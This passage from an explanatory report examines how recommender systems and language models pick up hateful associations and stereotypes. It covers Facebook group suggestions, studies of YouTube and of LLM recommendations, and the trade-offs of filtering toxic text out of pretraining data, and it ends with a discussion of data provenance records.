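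Group H scores higher because the measure counts overlap from both sides. It multiplies the share of A's members who are in H by the share of H's members who are in A, then takes the square root. These shares are 2% and 50% for the hateful group, and both are 5% for the hiking group. The measure would also favour a small choir with 200 of its 400 members in A, so it isn't biased towards hatred as such. Ranking only by the share of A's members in each group would put the hiking group first.

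Recommendations can then increase the similarity that produced them. If 1% of the other 9,800 members of A accept the suggestion, the hateful group gains 98 members and its similarity to A rises from 0.10 to 0.13. A recommender that retrains on this data will treat the two groups as more closely related, even though its own suggestions caused the increase.

Real systems combine many signals. Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system*, last updated in March 2025, lists signals that include the groups a user's friends have joined, topics the user has recently engaged with, and the similarity between the user and a group's members. Before scoring groups, the system removes those that break Meta's rules and those with very few members. It suggests both private and public groups, so a private hateful group that this filter misses could recruit through recommendations even if outsiders never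 see its posts.

### Facebook's 64% finding

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) quotes its statement that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of these joins came through the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features. Lee had also found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, most of which were private or secret. A few hyperactive users had a disproportionate influence on these groups.

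The 64% is a share of joins, so someone who joined five extremist groups could count five times. Later reports, including some by the news site The Markup, misstated it as 64% of the people who joined.

The 64% figure also comes without a comparable figure for ordinary groups. If recommendations accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups too, the tools were promoting groups in general, not extremist ones in particular. The figure doesn't show how many people would have joined anyway, either. Suppose 640 of 1,000 joins came through recommendations, and a quarter of those 640 would otherwise have happened through a search or a friend's invitation. The recommendations would then have caused 480 joins, or 48% of the total.

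Finally, the figure doesn't show how the tools chose the groups. Shared membership is a plausible explanation, but so are friends' memberships and the popularity of groups with very active members. The finding is strong evidence that Facebook's recommendations helped extremist groups grow, because it comes from researchers with access to data that outsiders lack. It is much weaker evidence that the recommender learned something specific from hateful groups.

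Facebook didn't answer the reporters' questions about how it had dealt with the problem. A spokeswoman said that the company had "learned a lot since 2016" and had strengthened its policies. Facebook's vice president for integrity published a longer reply, *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020), the day after the article appeared. Rosen wrote that the company stopped recommending groups that repeatedly broke its rules or shared false claims, and that it deleted some groups. Rosen didn't mention the 64% figure.

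### Checking Facebook's promise

In October 2020, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that the company had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup checked this with a panel of more than 1,900 US users whose browsers automatically sent it data from their Facebook pages. It found that 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended most often to the panel in December were political. Almost a quarter of the top 100 groups recommended to Trump voters were political, compared with 15% for Biden voters. The 115 panelists who hadn't voted received no political suggestions.

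Friendship explains little of this pattern. When Facebook recommended a political group, the user had a friend in it only 1.4% of the time for Trump voters and 2.4% for Biden voters. Facebook must have relied mostly on other signals, possibly including similarity to existing members, but the data can't show which ones.

Most of these groups weren't hateful. They included fan clubs for the television host Tucker Carlson and the government scientist Anthony Fauci. Some did contain violent posts. One group, which Facebook had recommended to 8% of the Trump voters, contained a call to hang Georgia's governor. The panel was also older, whiter and more educated than the US population, so the percentages may not hold for Facebook users in general.

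Zuckerberg promised in January 2021 to make Facebook's ban on recommending political groups permanent. The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* covers February to June of that year. Only one of the top 100 groups was now political, but just under a third of the 2,315 panelists still received at least one political suggestion. Facebook replied that the groups The Markup had identified made up only 0.2% of those recommended to the panel, and that it had recommended most of them to just one person each.

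Both figures can be accurate. If 0.2% of all suggestions are political, someone who sees 200 suggestions has a 33% chance of seeing at least one:

$$1-(1-0.002)^{200}\approx 0.33$$

A filter with a low error rate can therefore still fail at least once for a large share of users. The true rate was probably a little higher than 0.2%, because The Markup searched only for the names of parties and certain politicians.

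Internal documents explain part of the failure. According to The Markup's *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021), Facebook stored lists of suggestions on its servers and users' devices, and in some cases updated them only every 24 to 48 hours. It also judged whether a group was political by its last seven days of posts, so a group that avoided politics for a week came off the blocklist, even if it had discussed mostly politics for years. Both problems arose after the recommender had learned which groups to suggest, so retraining it wouldn't have fixed them.

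The documents also describe "Carol", an account Facebook's researchers created for a fictitious new user. Facebook recommended conspiracy theories to Carol within two days. The company dismissed this as a study of a hypothetical user, and one account is too few to show how common the experience was. But Carol's case does show that a person doesn't need a long history on the platform to receive such recommendations.

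### Categories built from profile fields

Platforms can also turn hateful text into categories without training a model on it. In September 2017, the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook let advertisers target people interested in "Jew hater". The category covered 2,274 people, and software had generated it from what users typed into profile fields such as education and employer. ProPublica paid $30 to promote three posts to this and similar audiences, and Facebook approved the posts within 15 minutes.

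Because the audience was small, Facebook's advertising tool suggested adding people interested in the "Second Amendment", the part of the US constitution that protects gun ownership. ProPublica's reporters presumed that the system had found a correlation between the two groups. If so, it had linked a large ordinary audience to a small hateful one, much as the recommender did in the membership example. But the reporters couldn't see the calculation, so the suggestion may have had another cause.

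Facebook removed the antisemitic categories and temporarily stopped advertisers from using those profile fields. It later restored about 5,000 common terms after people reviewed them. This was a sensible remedy because a reviewer can spot an openly hateful category name in seconds, though a hateful association between two innocent-looking categories is harder to find.

Facebook may also generate a page automatically when a user's profile lists an employer or interest that has no page. The Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, reported in 2022 that Facebook had generated about a fifth of the 119 pages it found for white-supremacist organisations. People can like these pages, and those likes can become input to a recommender. The watchdog's count doesn't show how often that happened.

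### Language models as recommenders

A chatbot that suggests restaurants or jobs can draw on stereotypes its language model learned from text. *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022) is an early, detailed test of this.

The researchers trained BERT on 3.2 million Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses in seven North American cities. The model learned to identify the business each review described, with the business's name hidden. The researchers then gave it requests that stated no preference, such as "Can you make a restaurant reservation for Keisha?", and changed only the name. They used lists of first names that are common among Black or white Americans, and recorded the top 20 suggestions for each request.

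Requests with Black-associated names produced 69.5% of the suggestions in the lowest price band, and requests with white-associated names produced the other 30.5%. The cheapest restaurants therefore came up about 2.3 times as often for the Black-associated names. Both percentages are shares of the lowest-priced suggestions, so they don't show what fraction of the suggestions for a name like Keisha were cheap.

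Other details had an effect too:

- White male names led to more bars and pubs, and female names to more desserts.
- "My brother and his boyfriend" led to more gay bars and other nightlife than "my brother and his girlfriend".
- A visit to a synagogue led to more expensive suggestions, on average, than a visit to a mosque.

Shen and colleagues didn't establish whether the shifts came from BERT's pretraining or from the reviews. The journal version, Shen et al. (2023), provides some evidence by counting the names in the reviews. The table gives the percentage of names that software classified as Black, with a simple average of the seven cities in the last column.

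| Price band | Boston | Columbus | Average of seven cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ (cheapest) | 2.4 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| $$ | 3.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| $$$ | 6.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| $$$$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

On average, Black names were slightly more common in reviews of cheap restaurants, so the model could have learned part of the association from those reviews. But the pattern seems too weak and inconsistent to explain the whole gap. In Boston, for example, Black names were less common in reviews of the cheapest restaurants than in the next two price bands. The model may also have linked names to neighbourhoods or cuisines, as the researchers suggest, or learned the association in pretraining.

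Hateful groups are an unlikely source of the stereotypes in either case, because BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and a collection of books and then trained further on restaurant reviews. These texts could contain an occasional racist passage, but they didn't come from hateful communities. The experiment therefore shows that a recommender can acquire racial and religious stereotypes from fairly ordinary text.

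The journal version also tests a remedy, which replaces names, family relationships and locations with a neutral mask in both the training reviews and the requests. This removes the measured shifts by design, because two requests that differed only in a name become identical. Accuracy fell only slightly. Masking only the requests reduced it significantly, since the model had never trained on masked text. Masking wouldn't remove other clues to a person's background, such as dialect.

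Tests of newer models have found similar shifts in other kinds of recommendation. For *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements to ask several open models whether to interview a man or an equally qualified woman. Most models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. The small test of Claude Haiku described earlier also found a bias by dialect.

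Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models* that a user's name alone could change how models ranked news articles. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Xu, Potka and Thomo, 2025) reports significant differences in the products that models suggest to different groups. Product differences are the hardest to judge because suggesting suitable hair products to a Black customer may be useful, but suggesting cheaper laptops would not be.

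None of these studies appears to trace the shifts to hateful text, since they vary only the request, not the training data. For jobs, ordinary text is the more likely source, as with other occupational stereotypes. Preferences can also enter a model without any posts, as when Scott and Roberts trained models on rewards learned from Reddit votes.

### Who receives extreme recommendations?

Studies of YouTube suggest that its recommender mostly shows extremist videos to people who already watch them. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for about 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. In earlier surveys, these viewers tended to express high levels of racial and gender resentment. Many subscribed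 to the channels or reached them through links on other sites, and people who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for them.

That pattern is expected from a system that learns from behaviour. It also counts against the idea that YouTube routinely led ordinary viewers to extremism, at least in 2020. YouTube had announced in early 2019 that it would recommend less borderline content, so the study can't show what happened before then.

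Browsing records can't fully separate what people want from what the recommender offers them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts that first copied a real user's viewing history. Some accounts then kept copying the user's choices, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content, with the largest difference for the heaviest partisan viewers. These viewers evidently chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have picked for them.

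A larger audit found a little more cause for concern. Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts to have different political leanings. Recommendations from channels classed as problematic, such as alt-right and conspiracy channels, became more common as the accounts watched more, especially for those furthest to the right. These never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations but, as with Facebook's political groups, the low rate still reached many accounts, with about 36% receiving at least one.

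These results are compatible with Facebook's 64% finding, because a recommender can produce most of the joins to extremist groups while mainly suggesting them to people who are already sympathetic. Facebook's figure also concerns groups, which people join and then keep seeing posts from, while the YouTube audits concern single videos. All three audits were done before YouTube adopted Gemini in its recommender, and nobody seems to have repeated them on the new system.

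### Training without hateful groups

No published study appears to have removed hateful groups from a recommender's training data and measured the effect. Platforms instead describe filters that stop the system from showing certain groups. In its account of Suggested Groups, Meta describes such a filter but doesn't mention whether the models still train on the behaviour of the excluded groups' members.

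The difference could be important. Return to the local news group, A, and suppose that a conspiracy group, C, has 900 members and shares 150 with A. Of those 150 people, 120 also belong to the hateful group, H, and no other member of C does. The similarity between A and C is 150 ÷ √(10,000 × 900), or 0.05. There are at least three ways to "remove" the hateful group:

| What the platform does | Does it still recommend H? | Similarity of A and C |
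|---|---|---|
| Hides H from suggestions | No | 0.05 |
| Deletes H's membership list from the training data | No | 0.05 |
| Deletes all data about H's 400 members | No | 0.01 |

The first two measures don't change the link between the news group and the conspiracy group, because H's members still belong to both. The third does change it, leaving A with 9,800 members, C with 780, and 30 people in common. But it also discards the data on everything else those 400 people follow, such as football and recipes, and the platform would have to decide how to serve them recommendations afterwards.

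A useful experiment would train the same recommender in each of these ways and count how often it suggested hateful or closely linked groups to people who had never joined one. It would also need a control that deleted 400 equally active members of an ordinary group, since losing any active users could change the results. Outsiders could try this on public data, but only a platform could test it on the system people use.

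Horwitz and Seetharaman describe a related proposal at Facebook, "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of content favoured disproportionately by hyperactive users. Under Facebook's measures of engagement, someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had far more influence than someone who interacted with 15, and the most active accounts were also much more partisan than average. Zuckerberg approved the change but had the team cut its weighting by 80%. The proposal targeted unusually active people, whatever their views, so even the full version wouldn't have shown how much a recommender learns from hateful groups.

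## Does filtering hateful text reduce the bias, and at what cost?

Filtering a language model's pretraining data makes its output less toxic. It also tends to make the model worse at recognising toxicity, and some filters remove writing by and about minorities at much higher rates than other text. The evidence on stereotypes is weaker. In small models, cleaning the data usually lowered the stereotype score for the targeted group but often worsened other groups' scores. Nobody seems to have tested whether filtering narrows the gaps between groups in classifiers' error rates.

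### How the filters work

The simplest filter deletes any page that contains a word from a list of banned terms. Google used this kind of filter to build C4. According to Dodge and colleagues, C4's list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A less strict version counts the matches and deletes only pages with many. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment tools can also serve censorship, describes this counting as a way to catch adult sites that address lists miss.

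A developer can filter pages without examining their text by listing the web addresses of unwanted sites and dropping every page from those sites. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, uses such a list, and filtering for the newer FineWeb also starts with one. This method takes little computation and removes a known hate forum completely, but it misses hateful text on sites that aren't listed. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) warns that address lists and keyword matching can both accidentally remove a lot of data.

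The third method uses a classifier, usually one trained on comments that people labelled. It gives each page or sentence a score from 0 to 1, and the developer removes everything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hateful text but also removes more harmless text. Dolma's builders used a small, fast classifier of this kind.

Many developers also run a quality filter, which keeps pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia but isn't designed to find hatred.

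It is getting harder to find out which filters a model's developer used. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and listed ten models or model families, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, whose reports mention no filter for harmful content. Other reports give the subject only a sentence or two. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, describes filters for sexual content and personal data, followed by safety post-training, but doesn't name hate speech as a category. It says future filtering will detect individual harms.

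### Why rare hatred makes filtering costly

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, 1% of them hateful, and a filter catches 90% of the hateful documents but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Removed | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Left | 1,000 | 940,500 |

The filter works in the sense that the hateful share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But of the 58,500 documents it removes, only about 15% are hateful:

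$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000+49{,}500}\approx 0.15$$

If 1% of documents were hateful and a filter caught 90% of them, it could wrongly flag only about 0.9% of harmless documents before most of what it removed was harmless. Real filters would need an even lower error rate, because recent audits found much less than 1% hateful text. They may also catch a smaller share of it, as Mendu and colleagues' HarmFormer did.

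Losing 5% of the harmless text would hardly matter if the errors were random, because web corpora are so large. But suppose that 2% of the harmless documents mention a particular minority and the filter flags 20% of those. If it flags just 4.7% of the other harmless documents, the total is still 49,500 false alarms, and the developer would see only the overall loss of 5%. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) concludes from such cases that filters need to remove less of the text people want and more of the text they don't.

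### Less toxic output, weaker detection

The main controlled test of its time is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues. They pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4, rebuilt without its word-list filter, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources. They used Perspective to score each document for toxicity, then removed documents scoring above 0.95 in one version and above 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 in others. For another version, they applied C4's original word list. They also made an "inverse" version of C4 by removing the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06.

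The researchers then tested each model in three ways. They had it continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and prompts about gender, race and religion, and counted the toxic continuations. They fine-tuned it to detect toxic or hateful text and tested it on four sets of examples. They also fine-tuned it to answer questions and tested it on about 30 datasets. The table gives the C4 results as average percentage changes from the model trained on the whole corpus.

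| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Above 0.95 removed | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 removed | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not given |

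Stricter filtering produced much less toxic output. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, the strictest filter cut the share of toxic continuations from 3.9% to 1.2%. This is the study's closest measure of hostility towards groups, although it wouldn't detect a politely worded stereotype.

The word list removed 21% of the text to achieve roughly what the 0.7 threshold achieved by removing only 14%. The results on the Pile were similar.

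Filtering weakened detection mainly on difficult examples. With the strictest filter, the score on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2, but the score on the hardest test, made of posts that people had written to fool a classifier, fell from 84.2 to 75.6. A model pretrained on little abusive text seems to learn the obvious cases from its labelled examples but struggle with the rest. This is consistent with the advantage HateBERT gained from pretraining on text from banned Reddit communities.

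The smaller differences are less certain, because the researchers trained each model only once. They report two sets of detection scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by almost two points on one test. A drop of 1% could therefore be chance, though scores for both corpora fell fairly steadily as the filters became stricter. The researchers also used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the models' output, which probably makes the filters look more effective than they are.

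Question answering may also have declined because a stricter filter leaves less text to learn from. No comparison model was trained with the same amount of text removed at random, so this can't be ruled out. A smaller corpus doesn't always hurt, though, since a quality filter that kept only 46% of C4 slightly improved question answering. Coalson and colleagues avoided the difference in corpus size by replacing flagged documents with clean ones.

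Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should use pretraining to make models good at recognising toxicity, and should deal with toxic output later. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had already compared the two approaches directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, filtered at toxicity thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The 0.05 threshold kept only 22% of the documents. They also tried filtering the output, by having the model write up to four continuations and returning the first one that a separate classifier scored as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic one if none qualified.

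The figures below are the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic.

| | All training text | Strictest training filter |
|---|---|---|
| No output filter | 44% | 17% |
| Output filter | 5% | 1% |

Filtering the model's output was much more effective than discarding 78% of the training documents. The strictest training filter also made the model about as bad at predicting ordinary web text as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered text. But the output filter leaves the model unchanged, so it protects only people who use the model through that filter.

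People who rated the texts agreed that the treated models were less toxic on average. But after strong filtering, they judged most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective to be harmless. About 30% of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". So beyond a certain point, lowering the toxicity score may mostly train the model to avoid naming minorities.

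### Whose text disappears

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without its banned-word list to find out what the list had removed. It removed about 8% of pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of all tokens, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a banned word. The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 topic groups. Groups that were mostly sexual contained only 31% of the pages. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

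The list also deleted a much larger share of pages in some varieties of English than in others. It removed 42% of the pages that a statistical model classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. Mentions of sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than mentions of races. The researchers read a sample of deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

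The dialect figures call for caution because they count every deleted page, including pornography, and the model that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, not web pages. The list also worsened an existing shortage. African American English made up only 0.07% of the finished corpus, which implies roughly 0.11% before filtering. Still, the difference between 42% and 6% is too large to dismiss, and Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text. Anyone who trains on a shared corpus also inherits its omissions, and *Position* points out that these developers may not know about them.

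Welbl and colleagues found that removing text by filtering hurt their models' predictions of text about some groups more than others. The unfiltered model predicted text about actresses and male actors almost equally well, but filtering made it worse at predicting text about actresses. Filtering also harmed predictions more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and most for text about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model already predicted African American English less well than White-aligned English, and filtering widened that gap.

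Filtering narrowed the dialect gap in toxic output in percentage points but widened it as a ratio. With tweets as prompts, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic continuation for 72% of those in African American English and 59% of those in White-aligned English. The strictest filter reduced these figures to 22% and 14%, so the gap shrank from 13 points to 8, but the ratio between the rates rose from 1.2 to 1.6. Human raters saw no clear difference between the dialects before or after filtering, so much of the gap may come from bias in Perspective, the classifier that scored toxicity.

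Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the broadest recent comparison of filters. They took five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English pages, and found every mention of a person who has an entry in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. They grouped these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", which covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. Then they applied seven filters to the text around the names. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

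| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, above 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check, above 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
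| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The researchers conclude that filters for harmful content consistently make women less visible. Dolma's classifier removed three times as large a share of mentions of Western women as of Western men. But the amounts removed are small, and with Perspective the difference is negligible. Part of the difference also reflects pornography, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor. The results by origin are mixed, and C4's list removed fewer mentions of post-colonial men than of Western men.

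These figures probably understate the effect of C4's list in practice, because the experiment removed single sentences, whereas C4's builders deleted whole pages. The method also counts only people notable enough to be in Wikidata, so it provides little evidence about how filters treat an anonymous post by a gay teenager or a sentence about Muslims in general.

The filters flagged different text as harmful, so corpora described as "filtered for toxicity" can be very different. Profanity-check, a free tool for detecting offensive language, flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. C4's list mostly matched words about sex, while the Hatebase list, which draws on a database of hate speech terms, mostly matched words about race and gender. One of the Hatebase list's five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to".

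The two quality filters slightly raised the share of harmful text. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of the harmful ones, and the one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the harmful ones. This may help explain why Longpre's team found that quality filters increased toxic output by 7–11%.

### Do stereotypes go too?

A filter for abusive text will miss most stereotypes, because people usually express them politely. Some researchers have therefore tried to filter out stereotypes directly.

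Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, developed a method with three steps:

1. They search sentences from Common Crawl for 97 words that can name a group, such as "Asian" or "blind". A small language model then discards other uses, such as "Asian cuisine" and "blind date".
2. A second model judges whether the sentence describes the group positively, neutrally or negatively.
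3. They delete negative sentences until these make up at most 1% of the sentences about each group.

This sharply reduced some associations. The chance that a sentence about Arab people contained "terrorist" fell to 46% of its previous level, and for "assaults" it fell to 26%. "Generosity" and "hospitality" became slightly more common. The chance that a sentence about white people contained "supremacist" fell to 19% of its previous level.

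Among the racial and ethnic groups studied, white people had the highest share of negative descriptions, at over 20%. That is a warning about what the method measures. Many of those sentences are probably reports of racist violence, not attacks on white people. One sentence that the method could delete reports that three white men made racist comments while assaulting someone. The 1% cap also requires a lot of deletion. If 20,000 of 100,000 sentences about a group are negative, only about 800 can stay:

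$$\frac{808}{80{,}000+808}\approx 1\%$$

The other 96% of the negative sentences would be removed, along with much of the record of what members of that group have done or suffered. Udagawa and colleagues showed that the method changes the corpus, but they didn't pretrain a model on the balanced text, so their work doesn't show whether the method changes a model.

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng and colleagues pretrained or further trained GPT-2 and TinyBERT, a very small relative of BERT, on altered versions of English Wikipedia. They altered the text for one group at a time, such as women or Muslims. In some versions they removed sentences that a detector had flagged as stereotyping the group, and in others they removed every sentence that mentioned it. In a third kind, they swapped groups, for example by exchanging "male" and "female".

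The stereotype score for the target group usually moved towards 50, the neutral value on StereoSet. Other groups' scores also moved, often away from 50. TinyBERT became more stereotyped about women after the researchers removed stereotypes about men from its pretraining data. GPT-2 became more stereotyped about Muslims whether they removed stereotypes about men or about women.

They also tried one larger model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia without any sentence that mentioned women.

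| StereoSet score for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 70.7 | 66.3 |
| Men | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Black people | 64.1 | 65.4 |
| White people | 67.7 | 65.1 |
| Christians | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Muslims | 59.5 | 55.5 |

The researchers emphasise the rises for Black people and Christians, but the fall for Muslims is more revealing. It is nearly as large as the fall for women, although the filter had nothing to do with Muslims. The baseline is Llama 2 before the extra training, not a copy trained on unfiltered Wikipedia, so even the improvement for women may come from the additional Wikipedia text rather than the filtering.

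Chance may explain many of the other shifts. The study used a single random starting point throughout, and Yahia and colleagues found that the starting point alone could move overall scores on a similar benchmark by almost four points. Swapping references to Black and white people shouldn't change a corpus's content about Christians, yet it raised TinyBERT's score for them. Zheng and colleagues treat this as evidence of unpredictable side effects, but random variation could also produce it. Repeating the experiment with several starting points would distinguish between these explanations. Until then, the practical advice to test every group after filtering, not just the group the filter is meant to help, is sound.

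None of this tests what happens when hateful text is removed, because Wikipedia contains very little of it. The closest test is still the comparison of Dolma with and without Reddit, where overall stereotype scores hardly changed.

### Error gaps

The claim that filtering pretraining data would make classifiers fairer is mostly guesswork. Longpre and colleagues measured how well filtered models detected toxicity on average, not the gaps in their false positive rates between groups. A filtered model could do worse on average and still have a smaller gap, or the reverse.

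Steed and colleagues found that labelled examples account for more of the gap than pretraining does, so any benefit from filtering would probably be small. Filtering could even widen the gap if it removes harmless pages about gay people, because the model would then see fewer examples of the word "gay" in ordinary use. Dixon and colleagues added such examples to reduce this bias.

Anyone who already has models pretrained at several filtering thresholds could run the missing experiment with fairly little extra work. They would fine-tune each model on the same labelled posts, then compare false positive rates on harmless sentences that differ only in the group they name.

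### Filter first, or correct later?

The best reason to filter training data is that post-training can fail or be reversed. Anyone can download an open model and train it to drop the behavior it learned in post-training, but if the model never learned something, they have to teach it. *Position* makes this point about information in general. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) supports it experimentally: filtering out text related to biological threats left models ignorant of the subject, even after deliberate tampering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which is also about dangerous knowledge, calls filtering the "safer option" while later safeguards remain weak. The dialect studies add a reason specific to bias, because they found prejudice in chatbots that had already gone through post-training.

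*Deep Ignorance* itself suggests, however, that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. An insult needs only common words, not the precise facts required to build a biological weapon. Welbl's results are consistent with this, since even the model trained on the cleanest 22% of C4 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 41% of toxic prompts.

The opposing view is that a model needs to know what hatred looks like to avoid it. Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan posts is the most direct evidence for this, and the weaker detection scores of Longpre's models trained on filtered data also support it. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) warns that simple filtering can leave a model unable to handle unsafe requests. For example, a chatbot asked why a meme is antisemitic needs to recognise the meme.

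Harmful text can also be rewritten or supplemented instead of removed. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a language model rewrites harmful pages to explain what is wrong with the original, which produced over 100 billion tokens of new text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds short reflections on safety to the pretraining text. In one of its tests, this stopped a model from acting on unsafe behaviour it had inferred from safe data, which neither filtering nor rewriting could do alone. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding stories of well-behaved AI systems helped more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones. These tests concern safety or the behaviour of AI systems, not prejudice against groups of people, so they support the general approach more than its use against learned bias.

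Correcting a model after pretraining can also make it worse at handling text by and about minorities. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2 after pretraining. One, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier, multiplied perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by 2.1 for harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 for harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised perplexity on African American English from about three times that on White-aligned English to almost 400 times. Xu and colleagues blame biased labels in the comments used by all four methods. The same labels affect pretraining filters that learn from such comments, so correcting the model later doesn't avoid the problem. These methods are old, though, and the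 study doesn't show how much harm today's preference training does.

For a company that controls a chatbot's post-training, the evidence on toxicity favours keeping most of the material and correcting the model later. Filtering makes more sense for a developer who releases a base model, because some people will use it without correction. *Alignment Pretraining*, which addresses a different problem, suggests adding good examples, putting bad ones in context, and removing only the worst. For hatred, that could mean blocking a short list of openly hateful sites and keeping news, history and arguments against hatred. This should remove far less writing by minorities than filtering by a word list, but no one appears to have compared the two on the same corpus.

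## What do records of data origin add?

A provenance record documents where data came from, how it was collected and on what terms. It lets a developer exclude a whole community's data, honour a deletion or retrain a model without one source, none of which a toxicity score allows. No published study seems to show that keeping these records reduces bias by itself. Labelling text during pretraining can make a model's output much less toxic, but the best-tested labels describe the text's content rather than its origin.

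### What a record contains

A toxicity score depends only on a comment's words, so "It was about time" looks equally harmless under a photo of a new bus stop and in a thread celebrating an attack on a mosque. A developer could tell the two comments apart if the data recorded the address of each thread.

| Entry | Invented example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | A thread on a public forum | Removing the site, or retraining without it |
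| Community | One board on that forum | Excluding the board and keeping the rest |
| Date | Posted in March, copied in May | Finding copies made before a ban |
| Method of collection | Crawl, licence or leak | Separating public posts from leaked ones |
| Terms | No AI training | Honouring an opt-out |
| Later deletions | Author deleted it in June | Dropping it from the next version |

Excluding a community's posts from training data doesn't remove hateful comments from ordinary sites. Detailed records also create a privacy risk, since a list of who posted on a neo-Nazi forum is sensitive personal data. A developer can avoid most of that risk by recording the community without the author's name, but still needs an identifier for each post to honour a person's deletion request.

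Even with a perfect record of data origin, removing a source from a finished model usually requires retraining it. FlexOlmo, an experimental model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has separate modules trained on different datasets, including one of Reddit text. A user can switch off a module without retraining the others, but this works only for sources that the developer separated in advance.

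### Where the record breaks

Suppose someone posts a joke about refugees in a members-only group. Another member uploads a screenshot of it to a public forum and types out the joke underneath. A crawler then copies the forum page.

| Step | What the record contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original post | Author, group, date, membership rules | Nothing important |
| Screenshot | Device and time of the screenshot | The group and author, unless they are visible in the picture |
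| Repost | Forum address, date, reposter's username | Any link to the original post |
| Crawl | Page address, date of the crawl | Any sign that the text was once private |
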